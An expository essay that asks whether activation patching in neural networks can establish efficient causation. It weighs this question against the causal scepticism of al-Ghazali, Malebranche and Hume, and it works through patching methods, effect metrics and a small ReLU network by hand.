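# Whether interventions inside a neural network can establish efficient causation: Hume's objection and activation patching

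## Efficient causes, regularities and the parts of a neural network

In activation patching, a researcher replaces some of a neural network's internal activity during one run with the corresponding activity from another run, then checks whether the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers in that field usually report their results in causal terms, saying that a part of the network causes a particular behaviour. Philosophers have long asked what could justify such a claim. Al-Ghazali in the eleventh century, Nicolas Malebranche in the seventeenth and David Hume in the eighteenth all argued that we observe one event following another but never the power by which one brings about the other.

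Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a cluster of activity inside the model as it completed this sentence, which they labelled "Texas". They suppressed that cluster and switched on another, labelled "California", which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". This method is related to patching but is not patching in the strict sense, because the researchers chose the strength of the new activity themselves. Some of their other swaps needed stronger activity, mostly when the replacement was not a US state. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025),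 concludes that "the model is using the intermediate step to determine its answer".

The answer clearly changed when the researchers changed the activity, but "using" and "determine" imply more than that. Such wording is typical of the field. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the field as a search for components "causally responsible" for behaviours, and *HydraHead* (2026) treats a large drop in performance after a patch as the sign of a "causally indispensable component". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that to report that part of a network "mediates" or "controls" a behaviour is to make a claim about causal influence. It also complains that words such as "mechanism" stand for different quantities in different papers.

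### What an efficient cause is

Aristotle distinguished four kinds of answer to the question "why?". In the case of a bronze statue, the bronze is the material cause, the shape is the formal cause, and the statue's purpose is the final cause. The efficient cause is what brings the statue about, which Aristotle, in *Four Causes*, a passage from the *Physics*, calls the "initiating source of change or rest". He preferred to name the art of bronze-casting as this cause rather than the sculptor, so identifying the efficient cause takes more than identifying who made the statue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality*, he chose the art because the sculptor only exercises that knowledge in making the statue, and the knowledge is what makes the steps of the production intelligible.

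Someone who asks why the model answered "Austin" might be asking about the chips it runs on, the form of the computation, or the purpose its developers trained it for. Researchers use patching experiments to look for the efficient cause.

The scholastics, who taught philosophy in Aristotle's tradition during and after the Middle Ages, explained efficient causes in terms of powers. Francisco Suárez, a Spanish scholastic of the late sixteenth century, gave one of the most careful accounts. As the philosopher Alfred Freddoso reconstructs it in *Suarez on Metaphysical Inquiry, Efficient Causality, and Divine Action*, an efficient cause is an extrinsic principle from which an effect emanates by means of an action. A "principle" is anything on which a thing depends for its being, so all four of Aristotle's causes qualify. "Extrinsic" rules out matter and form, which are part of the thing they cause,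 as bronze is part of a statue. "Action" rules out the purpose, and also mere conditions, such as a fire's nearness to the log it burns. To act is to exercise a power, which *Suárez's metaphysics of efficient causation* describes as a thing's capacity to perform a certain kind of action and thereby produce a certain kind of effect.

Suárez also wanted a cause to be described by the feature that produces its effect. *What an Efficient Cause Is*, a set of notes on his definition, gives the example of a doctor who builds a house. The doctor builds it as a builder, and the medical training plays no part. Interpretability researchers face the same problem, because the activations they swap may carry much information irrelevant to the model's answer.

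A regularity, unlike a power, is only a pattern in which events of one kind are always, or usually, followed by events of another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* gives the example of a cup of coffee that perked its drinker up, as coffee often does. On a regularity theory, the recurring pattern makes the single case causal, without assuming any power in the coffee. Suárez's tradition treats the single case as more basic. This coffee acts on this drinker, and any general pattern is a by-product of many such actions. Freddoso quotes the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright, who thinks stable patterns are rare outside astronomy and the laboratory because almost everywhere else causes interfere with one another.

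An experimenter who doubts whether a particular change in a network is a case of real production will not find a test for it in Suárez's richer notion of efficient causation. He defined efficient causation through action, which is already a causal idea, and did not try to reduce it to anything else. He assumed that ordinary cases of causing are what they seem to be.

### What there is inside a network

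A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from an earlier one. The last list is the output. Each new number is typically a weighted sum of the old numbers followed by a simple adjustment. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the layers compute along the way are called activations, and they vary with the input.

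In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a network small enough to follow by hand. It takes two pairs of inputs, each input 0 or 1, and checks whether both pairs match or neither does. A pair matches when its two inputs are equal. The first layer has four units. One subtracts the second input from the first, another subtracts the first from the second, and the other two do the same with the third and fourth inputs. Each unit then replaces any negative result with zero, a step called ReLU.

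For the input 1, 1, 0, 1 the four activations are 0, 0, 0, 1, and the 1 marks the mismatch in the second pair. Later layers combine the activations into a single output, which is zero if both pairs match and positive otherwise, so here it is positive. If we keep the input the same but set the fourth activation to 0, the value it would have had for the input 1, 1, 1, 1, the output drops to zero. The network then gives the answer for two matching pairs, although its input still contains a mismatch.

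A language model is a calculation of the same general kind on an enormous scale, almost always built on a design called the transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. Attention layers move information between token positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that do this separately. A head working at the end of the sentence, for example, can use what earlier layers computed at "Dallas". Layers of neurons between the attention layers process the information at each position on its own.

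Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable substitute for the neuron layers, made of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. "Texas" in the opening case is a group of these features. From here on, "component" means any part of a network that a researcher can alter separately, whether a neuron, a head, a whole layer or a direction in the space of activations. A feature is roughly such a direction.

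### Writing a network as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with a function for each, which fixes its value from the values of others. To run the model, one fills in the variables that depend on nothing else and computes the rest in order. To intervene on a variable, one discards its function and puts a constant in its place. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes out a simple network in this form:

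$$A = f(X), \quad B = g(A), \quad Y = h(B)$$

X is the input, A and B are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. If a researcher sets A to the value it had on another input, the equation for A no longer applies for that run, but the equations for B and Y still hold. The network has no internal randomness, so the same input with the same intervention always gives the same Y.

Neural networks fit this format unusually well. An epidemiologist who draws up a causal model of a disease has to estimate its functions from data, whereas a neural network's functions are the program itself and can be inspected directly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) say in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense the low-level causal facts about such a system are already known, since its weights and functions explain everything it does. An account in terms that people can understand is still missing.

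*Causal Abstraction* defines one variable as a parent of another if, for some setting of the remaining variables, changing the first changes the value of the second. This is a fact about functions. Definitions in this literature call each function a "mechanism" and describe it as "producing" a value, but any function would qualify, including the formulas in a spreadsheet. Writing a network as a causal model therefore specifies which variables depend on which, but leaves open whether an activation has anything like a power in Suárez's sense.

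### Four claims about the swap

"The Texas features cause the answer" can express at least four claims:

1. Regularity: events of one kind are always, or usually, followed by events of another. Whenever researchers make this swap in this model on this prompt, "Sacramento" follows.
2. Dependence, or difference-making: the effect would have been different had the cause been different. On the run in which the model answered "Sacramento", it would have answered "Austin" had the researchers left the Texas features alone.
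3. Production: the cause brings its effect about, usually through a connected process. Activity in the Texas features, passing from layer to layer, brings about "Austin" on an ordinary run.
4. Mechanism: parts whose activities and organisation together bring about a behaviour. The model gets from the city to the state and from the state to the capital, and the Texas features are the part that links the two steps.

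Regularity can exist without dependence. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. The ripples vary reliably with the word, but the pond doesn't use that information. Activations can likewise track some property of a sentence without the output depending on them.

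Dependence without production is just as easy to find. Aristotle called the pilot's absence a cause of the shipwreck, and the ship would have survived had the pilot been aboard. But an absence exercises no power, so Suárez counted omissions as causes only in a moral sense. The philosopher Ned Hall has argued that dependence and production are two different concepts of cause.

Establishing a mechanism requires the most evidence. Millière and Buckner require an account of the parts, how they interact, and how their organisation produces the behaviour, but the swap alone shows only one point at which the answer can be changed. Lindsey and colleagues had further evidence. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the Texas features weakened, while the features that push the model towards naming a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for the word "capital", the reverse happened.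 These results are evidence about organisation, though their way of intervening guarantees some of the agreement with their diagram in the earlier layers. They also report that the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut that skips the state, so the fourth claim, as worded above, describes at most part of how the model reaches the answer "Austin".

None of the four mentions necessity. A cause is necessarily connected to its effect if, given the cause, the effect had to follow. Jordan (2011), in *Causal Skepticism and the Destruction of Antiquity*, finds this idea in Aristotle's remark that the hot can only heat and in Suárez's view that any power that lacks reason acts by natural necessity, but concedes that most scholars read the ancient texts differently.

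Interpretability researchers use "necessary" in a different sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the component. The behaviour then requires the component, but this leaves open whether the behaviour has to occur when the component is present. Researchers call a component "sufficient" if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. They test for this by patching the component in and seeing whether the behaviour appears, which doesn't show that it had to appear.

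## The arguments of al-Ghazali, Malebranche and Hume against perceived necessary connection

When a ball of cotton touches a flame and burns, we say that the fire burned it. The theologian al-Ghazali (c. 1056–1111) asked what justifies this claim, since we see only the contact and then the burning. He was arguing against philosophers who held that fire makes the burning necessary. Malebranche and Hume later raised the same doubt about colliding bodies and about our own acts of will.

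The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Arabic and Islamic Thought* describes two schools of Islamic theology and a separate movement of philosophers. The Mu'tazilite theologians thought God brings about most changes in the world but people produce their own actions, because otherwise God could not justly punish them. The Ash'arites, to whom al-Ghazali belonged, thought this limited God's power and tended to hold that God is the only agent. The philosophers continued Aristotle's work and counted natural bodies such as fire among efficient causes. Avicenna (c. 980–1037) was the most influential of them.

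### Avicenna on what repetition reveals

Avicenna held that once a cause exists, its effect must exist too. He argued that if something could equally well produce an effect or fail to produce it, there is no more reason to call it the cause than not to. Something more must determine whether the effect occurs, and by "cause" he meant whatever is sufficient to do so. Fire next to wet cotton is therefore not yet a cause of burning, but when fire touches dry cotton and nothing interferes, the cotton must burn.

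Avicenna also explained how we learn such things. People who swallow scammony, a plant used as a laxative, purge bile. He thought that after seeing this many times, we reason, usually without noticing, that such a regular connection cannot be an accident, and that scammony must purge bile by its nature. He called this "experience". It makes us certain that scammony purges bile, but it does not tell us why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Occasionalism* quotes a passage in which he leaves open whether scammony works through a power inside it, a property or some relation.

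Avicenna saw that this kind of reasoning could go wrong. Someone who had lived only among black people would have seen every child born black, and might conclude that all human beings are black. He answered that experience supports a conclusion only about the range of cases it covered, and only where no obstacle intervenes. In this example, the range is births among that people.

### Al-Ghazali on burning with fire and burning by it

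Al-Ghazali argued against necessary connection in the seventeenth discussion of *The Incoherence of the Philosophers* (around 1095). He wanted to defend miracles such as Abraham's survival in the furnace, which could not have happened if fire must burn whatever it touches. He therefore set out to show that contact without burning is possible.

Al-Ghazali argued that contact with fire and burning are two different things, and that affirming one is not affirming the other. We can conceive of cotton that touches fire and stays white, or of cotton that turns to ash with no fire near it. He thought this was enough to show that the connection is not necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali* (2007) explains that for Avicenna, "fire burns cotton" is necessary if it is true at all times. For al-Ghazali, even a regularity without exceptions is not necessary if things could have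 been otherwise.

Al-Ghazali also argued that the philosophers' only proof that fire burns cotton was that people had seen cotton burn on contact with fire. Such observations show, in the translation that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, that "one is with the other, not that it is by it". Other Ash'arites had said this before him. However often we repeat the observation, it is equally consistent with the fire burning the cotton and with God burning the cotton whenever fire touches it. Al-Ghazali added that fire cannot act at all, because only something with knowledge and a will can act. That claim depends on his definition of an agent, and a reader can reject it and still accept the argument about observation.

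He gave a second example, of a man blind from birth who has never heard of the difference between night and day. If someone cures him in the daytime, he will think that opening his eyes produces the colours he sees. Al-Ghazali used the example to argue against inferring causes from observation, but it also applies to some experiments. The man could close and open his eyes as often as he liked, making the colours vanish and return each time, without learning that they also depend on daylight.

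Averroes (1126–1198), a philosopher of the generation after al-Ghazali's death, wrote a reply to the whole book. He accused al-Ghazali of misreporting the philosophers, who knew that fire sometimes fails to burn what it touches, for instance when the object is covered in talc. They held only that burning follows when nothing prevents it. Al-Ghazali could accept this and still ask how anyone knows that burning must follow when nothing prevents it. Averroes also argued that we plainly have some knowledge of nature and that to know nature is to know its causes. This assumes that natural science gives us more than reliable regularities, which al-Ghazali's argument puts in doubt.

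Scholars disagree over whether al-Ghazali was an occasionalist. He wrote that God creates the cause and the effect "side by side", and Marmura, who translated the *Incoherence*, thought he never departed from the occasionalism of his school. Griffel and Moad think he left the question open. In the twentieth discussion, he says God could turn iron into a garment either directly or through natural causes not yet discovered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he still held in his last work, finished days before his death, that nobody can settle the matter. He also believed that God never departs from his habits, so a world where fire has real effects would look the same to every observer as one where God does everything. *Ibn Sīnā and al-Ghazālī on Causality as Necessary Connection, and Occasionalism* (2025) instead finds support for occasionalism in his views on necessity,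 arguing that he implicitly separated the necessity of statements from necessity in things. If Griffel and Moad are right, the cotton example shows a limit on our evidence and leaves open whether fire has real effects.

### Malebranche's test for a true cause

Nicolas Malebranche (1638–1715), a French follower of Descartes, accepted occasionalism without such hesitation. He was concerned less with miracles than with the nature of matter. Descartes had taught that matter is nothing but extension in space, and Malebranche could find only shapes, distances and movements in the idea of extension. In one of his dialogues, a character supposes that a chair could move itself and asks which way it would go, how fast, and when it would start. The character argues that the chair would need a mind to decide these things.

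In *The Search for Truth* (1674–75), Malebranche defined a true cause as one that the mind perceives to be necessarily connected with its effect. Bodies do not meet this definition, for the reason just given. Human minds do not meet it either, because we perceive no necessary connection between willing to move an arm and the arm's moving. Physiologists of his day believed that a fine fluid called "animal spirits" ran through the nerves and moved the muscles. Malebranche pointed out that nobody knows how to use this fluid to move a finger, whereas even a man too weak to overturn a tower knows what overturning it would take. He admitted that we feel an effort when we raise an arm and that the arm rises at that moment, but he denied that the effort moves the arm.

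Only God's will passes the test, because we cannot conceive of an all-powerful being willing a body to move and the body staying still. Malebranche concluded that God is the only true cause and that what we ordinarily call causes are occasions on which God acts. Fisher (2011), in *Causal and Logical Necessity in Malebranche's Occasionalism*, calls this the "no necessary connection" argument, and Leibniz considered it Malebranche's strongest.

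Malebranche's definition of a true cause includes perception, so he can go straight from "we perceive no necessary connection between fire and burning" to "fire is not a true cause of burning". Someone who thinks that powers can exist unperceived will accept only that we do not know fire to be a true cause. His one successful example is the will of an all-powerful being, which must take effect because a being whose will failed would not be all-powerful. This example is unusual because the necessity comes from the meaning of "all-powerful", and nobody discovers it by observing God move something.

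### Hume's search for the impression of power

Hume set out his account of causation in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). The seventh section of the *Enquiry*, *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, starts from a theory about where ideas come from. Impressions are what we sense or feel, and every simple idea is a copy of an impression. Complex ideas can combine simple ones in new ways. We can therefore clarify an obscure idea by finding the impression behind it. Hume thought no ideas in metaphysics were more obscure than those of power and necessary connection, so he looked for the impression behind them.

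Hume began with external objects. When one billiard ball strikes another, we see the first ball move and then the second, but nothing that ties the two movements together. A power is a power to produce a particular effect, so Hume argued that anyone who perceived the power in the first ball could predict what the second would do before ever seeing a collision, which nobody can. Similarly, we know that heat accompanies flame only because we have felt it.

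In a footnote, Hume considers John Locke's suggestion that we get the idea of power by reasoning. We see new things come about and infer that something must be able to produce them. Hume answers that reasoning can never give us a new simple idea. Avicenna's inference from the effects of scammony to its nature would face the same objection, since anyone who makes it must already have an idea of what a nature does.

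### Why moving an arm reveals no power

We act as well as observe, and it is natural to think that we feel our own power whenever we raise an arm. If we do, an intervention might reveal something that observation cannot, because the experimenter brings about the first event herself. In Section VII of the *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume spends more time on the idea that we feel our own power than on billiard balls.

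Hume argues that if we perceived the will's power over the body, we would understand how a mind can act on matter, but nothing in nature is more mysterious. We would also know the limits of this power without relying on experience. Yet only experience teaches us that we can move our tongue and fingers at will but not our heart or liver.

Hume then describes a man whose arm has just become paralysed. At first the man often tries to move it, and he is then as conscious of a power to move it as a healthy man would be, though he has no such power. Hume assumes that we are never mistaken about what we are conscious of, so what the paralysed man is conscious of cannot be a power. The healthy man is conscious of the same thing, so he is not conscious of a power either. Each man learns what his will can do by seeing whether his arm moves.

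A critic could question the assumption about consciousness by saying that the healthy man really does perceive a power and the paralysed man only seems to, just as one traveller may see an oasis and another hallucinate one. But neither man could tell from the feeling alone whether he was perceiving a power or only seeming to. That is enough to support Hume's more modest claim that we learn from experience what our will can do.

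Hume's last argument about the body comes from anatomy. The will moves the arm only through a series of events in the nerves, muscles and animal spirits, and perhaps in things smaller still. So when we will the arm to move, a quite different event, unknown to us, happens first. To perceive a power we would have to know its effect, and we do not know the immediate effect of our willing. Malebranche had used the same ignorance to argue that only God can move our arms, while Hume concludes from it that we do not feel a power at work when we move them.

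Hume denies, for much the same reasons, that we perceive a power when we call an idea to mind, even though no nerves or muscles seem to come between the will and the idea. He argues that we do not understand how a mind produces an idea, and that we learn only from experience how far our control extends. We control our thoughts better than our feelings, and both better in the morning than in the evening, or before a heavy meal than after it. He suggests that the effect may depend on some hidden structure of parts, and that if we do not know this structure, we do not know the power either.

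Others had traced our idea of power to the feeling of effort when we push against something heavy. Hume answers in a note that we ascribe power in many cases where there is no effort, such as to lifeless matter or to our own minds in ordinary thinking. He adds that we cannot know in advance from the feeling what will follow it, but concedes that it enters into most people's rough idea of power.

A researcher who patches an activation is in much the same position as someone raising an arm. If she records the activations between the patch and the output, she observes more events in the series but never perceives that one must follow another. She may feel that she is making something happen, but so did Hume's paralysed man. So if interventions are better evidence than observations, it is not because the experimenter perceives a power in her own act. Philosophers who defend interventions usually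 argue that they rule out explanations that observation leaves open, and Hume's argument about the will does not count against this. Hume himself wrote that the immediate use of the sciences is to teach us to control events through their causes.

The comparison fails in one respect, because people who raise an arm know nothing about what happens in their nerves, whereas the researcher can inspect every function between the patch and the output. But if inspecting those functions reveals a necessary connection, she doesn't need to intervene to find it.

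### Why Hume rejected occasionalism

Hume agrees with the occasionalists up to this point. They noticed that we perceive no power in bodies or in our own wills, and concluded that God must produce the effects. Hume objects that this conclusion is so far beyond our experience that we should distrust the reasoning, however sound each step may look. He writes that we have reached "fairy land", where our ordinary methods of argument have no authority.

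Hume's other objection is that if our ignorance of how a body acts were a reason to deny that it acts, as the occasionalists claim, we would have to deny that God acts as well. We are just as ignorant of how a mind acts, even a supreme one, because we form our idea of God by reflecting on our own minds, and we find no power there.

Hume's objection would still apply if Malebranche answered that an all-powerful will, by definition, cannot fail. That definition relies on the word "powerful", and Hume argues that nobody has found an impression that gives the word the meaning Malebranche needs.

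### Habit and the two definitions of cause

Hume has now found no power in any single case, in bodies or in minds, so the words "power" and "connexion" seem to have no meaning. He avoids this conclusion by turning to repeated cases. After seeing one collision, we can say only that one movement followed another. After seeing many, we say that the two are connected. The later collisions are just like the first, so the difference must lie in us. When we see one ball strike another, habit now carries our thoughts to the second ball's movement. We feel this transition, and Hume says that this feeling is the impression from which we get the idea of necessary connection.

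Edward Craig, a modern interpreter of Hume, thought Hume was careless to trace the idea of necessary connection to a feeling of habit. Millican (2024) reports in *Hume as Regularity Theorist—After All!* that Craig noticed Hume had rejected every earlier candidate for the idea's source because it did not let us predict an effect before experience, and that the feeling of habit does not let us do so either. The objection is a problem for Hume's account of where the idea comes from, but it does not restore any of the candidates he rejected.

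Hume then gives two definitions of cause. The first is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the one are followed by objects similar to the other. The second is an object that is followed by another and whose appearance always makes us think of that other. In his example, to say that a string's vibration causes a sound is to say either that similar sounds have followed all similar vibrations, or that we expect the sound when we perceive the vibration.

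Hume adds to the first definition, as if he were only rephrasing it, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." But the definition describes a regularity, which does not imply the dependence described in the addition. Fire may always follow when someone drops a lit match into petrol, even if on one occasion a spark would have started the fire without the match. Hume may have thought the two equivalent because of a rule in his *Treatise* that the same effect never arises except from the same cause, so where there is no cause of that kind there is no such effect. But this rule is still a generalisation about what actually happens, while a counterfactual is about a case that did not happen.

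In *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, the corresponding section of the *Treatise*, Hume looks for the same impression and finds it in the same place. His definitions there require the cause to be next to its effect as well as before it, and lack the counterfactual addition. He is also much blunter in the *Treatise* about necessity, which "exists in the mind, not in objects". Millican, in *Notes on Hume on Causation*, counts only two passages in the *Enquiry* that suggest this, and thinks Hume takes back the more prominent one in the next paragraph.

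In the *Treatise*, Hume argues that every cause is an efficient cause, because our idea of efficiency comes from constant conjunction. He therefore rejects the distinction between efficient, formal, material and final causes, as well as the occasionalists' distinction between a cause and an occasion. If events of one kind constantly follow events of another, the earlier events are real causes, and otherwise they are not causes in any sense. On this view, if an activation regularly precedes an output, there is no further question of whether it is the output's efficient cause.

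### Necessity unperceived, unknown or absent

Someone who denies that there is a necessary connection between fire and burning may mean that nobody perceives one, that nobody can know of one, or that none exists. Al-Ghazali, Malebranche and Hume all deny that we perceive necessary connections between natural events. It follows that we cannot know of them only if we also cannot infer a connection that we do not perceive. Avicenna thought that we can. Hume meant his reply to Locke to rule out such an inference, but the reply depends on his theory that every simple idea copies an impression.

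The third denial needs a separate argument, since our not knowing of something is usually no reason to think that it does not exist. Al-Ghazali argued that natural connections are not necessary because we can conceive of one event without the other. This argument does not depend on our ignorance, and it allows that fire could be a real cause whose effect might not have followed. Malebranche derived the third denial from his definition, and made an exception for God. Hume's interpreters disagree mainly about whether he denied that necessary connections exist.

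On the traditional reading, Hume held that causation in the world is only regularity. Sceptical realists, among them John Wright, Edward Craig and Galen Strawson, argued in the 1980s that Hume believed in real powers and denied only that we can understand them. They point out that he often writes of "secret" powers and causes, and Strawson goes through about sixty such passages. On the projectivist reading that Simon Blackburn proposed in 1990, repetition changes how we think without revealing anything new in the events. When we call two events connected, we express our settled readiness to infer one from the other, and we can do this well or badly.

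Millican once favoured the projectivist reading and now defends the traditional one. His main evidence comes from passages in which Hume applies his definitions. Hume's rules for judging causes and effects depend on regularities, not on our expectations. He argues from the constant conjunction of bodily motions and thoughts that matter may cause thought. Hume also defines necessity twice, once as constant conjunction and once as the inference we draw, and applies both definitions to free will. His opponents in that debate say that physical causes involve some further necessity that human actions lack, and Hume answers that we can have no idea of such a necessity. This is hard to reconcile with sceptical realism, because sceptical realists attribute to Hume the view he rejects here.

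Millican challenges Blackburn's projectivist reading of Hume by pointing to Hume's remark that the mind tends to "spread itself on external objects". In context, Hume is explaining why people wrongly resist his theory, though projectivists treat the remark as a statement of the theory itself. Hume also attributes causal judgements to reason, which discovers objects as they are, and contrasts reason with taste, which colours them with our feelings.

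Millican makes a strong case about how Hume identified causes. He is less sure how the two definitions fit together, and allows that Hume may have been confused about it. The readings matter because they differ on what a successful patch leaves undiscovered. If causes are only regularities, a researcher who finds a reliable regularity between an activation and an output has found a cause in the only sense there is. Sceptical realists would add that a power lies behind the regularity and that no experiment could show us what it is. Projectivists would say that she can properly call the activation and the output connected, but that she would not be describing a further tie between them.

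### The argument in steps

None of the three philosophers wrote the argument out in the following form, and none would have accepted all of it. Applied to experiments on neural networks, it runs:

1. Anyone who perceived a necessary connection in a single case could say what had to follow without having seen similar cases. This is Hume's test.
2. Nobody can do this by watching a single case, such as cotton touching fire or one billiard ball striking another.
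3. Nobody can do it by bringing about the first event, as when we raise an arm.
4. In a series of similar cases, the events themselves contain nothing that each single case lacks. Repetition adds only our habit of expecting the effect.
5. So experience never presents a necessary connection, whether we watch or act. (From 1 to 4.)
6. If experience never presents a necessary connection, we cannot establish one by reasoning from experience. Avicenna would have rejected this.
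7. So no observation or experiment can establish that one event necessitates another. (From 5 and 6.)
8. A cause produces its effect only if it necessitates it. Avicenna and Malebranche accepted this, but al-Ghazali left room for causes that do not necessitate.
9. So no observation or experiment can establish that a cause produces its effect. (From 7 and 8.)
10. An experiment that cannot establish production can establish at most a regularity. Hume could say this because he treated dependence as regularity in other words.
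11. So activation patching, which is an experiment, can establish at most that outputs of one kind regularly follow patches of one kind. (From 9 and 10.)

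## How activation patching works and what it measures

To judge whether activation patching can establish more than a regularity, we need to know what a researcher does in the experiment and what the resulting number measures.

A language model might complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use these prompts to show how a researcher would look for the parts of the model that deal with the landmark:

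1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in", the source input, and store the activation of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", the base input, and record the output.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one.
4. Let the later layers compute as usual from the altered activation.
5. Compare the output with the one from step 2, for instance by checking how far "Paris" has gained on "Rome".

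The researcher then repeats this for every component of interest, such as every attention head.

Let $c(x)$ be the component's activation on input $x$, $r(x)$ everything else that the later layers use, and $F$ the computation those layers perform. With base input $b$ and source input $s$, the ordinary and patched outputs are:

$$Y(x) = F(c(x), r(x)), \qquad Y_{\text{patched}} = F(c(s), r(b))$$

A patch is informative because it combines part of one run with the rest of another. If the researcher replaced everything the later layers use, the patched run would just repeat the source run. However, the combination may be a state that no ordinary input produces.

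The source prompt determines what the experiment can find, because a patch only tests for facts on which the two prompts differ. The model's activations on "The Colosseum is in" carry several facts, such as that the sentence is in English and that it is about a particular landmark. With the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, the researcher would be looking for the parts that track the language. Heimersheim and Nanda also compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts would find components that respond to the person but miss any that only encode that the answer should be a country.

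### Scoring the change in output

A language model's raw score for a possible next token is that token's logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often measure the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call one prompt "clean" and the other "corrupted". They patch activations from the clean run into the corrupted run and compute a normalised effect:

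$$E = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean run's value. Suppose "Paris" leads "Rome" by 4 on a clean prompt about the Eiffel Tower and trails it by 4 on a corrupted prompt about the Colosseum. If patching one head into the corrupted run gives "Paris" a lead of 2, the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. The effect is negative if the component lowers the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's.

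The choice of measure can change which components look important. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component which adds 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They trust the logit difference most, but it can also mislead. The corrupted prompt usually makes the model favour the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower the wrong answer's score and look like a partial recovery.

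### Which question each variant answers

Denoising puts a component's clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising tests whether the behaviour survives when the component's corrupted activation is put into a clean run.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose the model gives the right answer only if components A and B both carry the right information. Noising A alone will break the behaviour, but denoising A alone won't restore it, because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A has no effect because B still carries the right information. A researcher who used only noising would then wrongly conclude that A plays no part.

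Denoising a late component can also hide the role of earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects the head's output on the clean run. Noising shows that the head matters too.

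Researchers still describe the two tests as tests of sufficiency and necessity. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score language models' answers. The library uses noising by default and divides the patch's effect by the original score gap between a preferred and a rejected answer, so 1 means the patch removed the whole gap.

Ablation needs no source prompt. The researcher sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. Zero is an arbitrary choice, since it has no special meaning inside a network. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on anything the component supplies, whereas a patch between two similar prompts tests for one particular difference. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al.) says that ablation studies try to find out whether a model uses a concept, and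 do not describe how the model uses it.

An ordinary patch affects everything that depends on the patched component, whereas path patching confines the change to chosen connections. Suppose that patching A changes C. A might act on C only through B, or it might act on C directly while B also takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the effect. Ordinary patches of single components look the same in both cases. Patching only the direct connection from A to C distinguishes them, because C will then change only if A acts on it directly.

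### Patching a small network by hand

The network that Geiger and colleagues use to compare two pairs of inputs is simple enough to patch with pencil and paper. It should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if exactly one matches. In symbols, the four units of its first layer are:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$
$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

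When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The sum $h_3 + h_4$ does the same for the second pair. The second layer compares these sums and also passes them on:

$$g_1 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \quad g_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2)$$
$$g_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \quad g_4 = \text{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4)$$

The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

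$$Y = \text{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4)$$

The network's answer is "true" when $Y$ is 0 and "false" when $Y$ is positive. If exactly one pair matches, $Y$ is 1 − 0.99, or 0.01. If neither matches, the sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98, which the ReLU changes to 0.

In this example, the base input is 1, 0, 1, 0, where neither pair matches, and the source input is 0, 0, 0, 0, where both match. The patch replaces $h_1$ and $h_2$ with their values from the source run, which are both 0.

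| Run | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $g_1, g_2, g_3, g_4$ | $Y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | true |
| Source | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | true |
| Patched | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | false |

The patched run gives "false", although the network answers "true" on both of the original inputs. The later layers have received a match from one run and a mismatch from the other.

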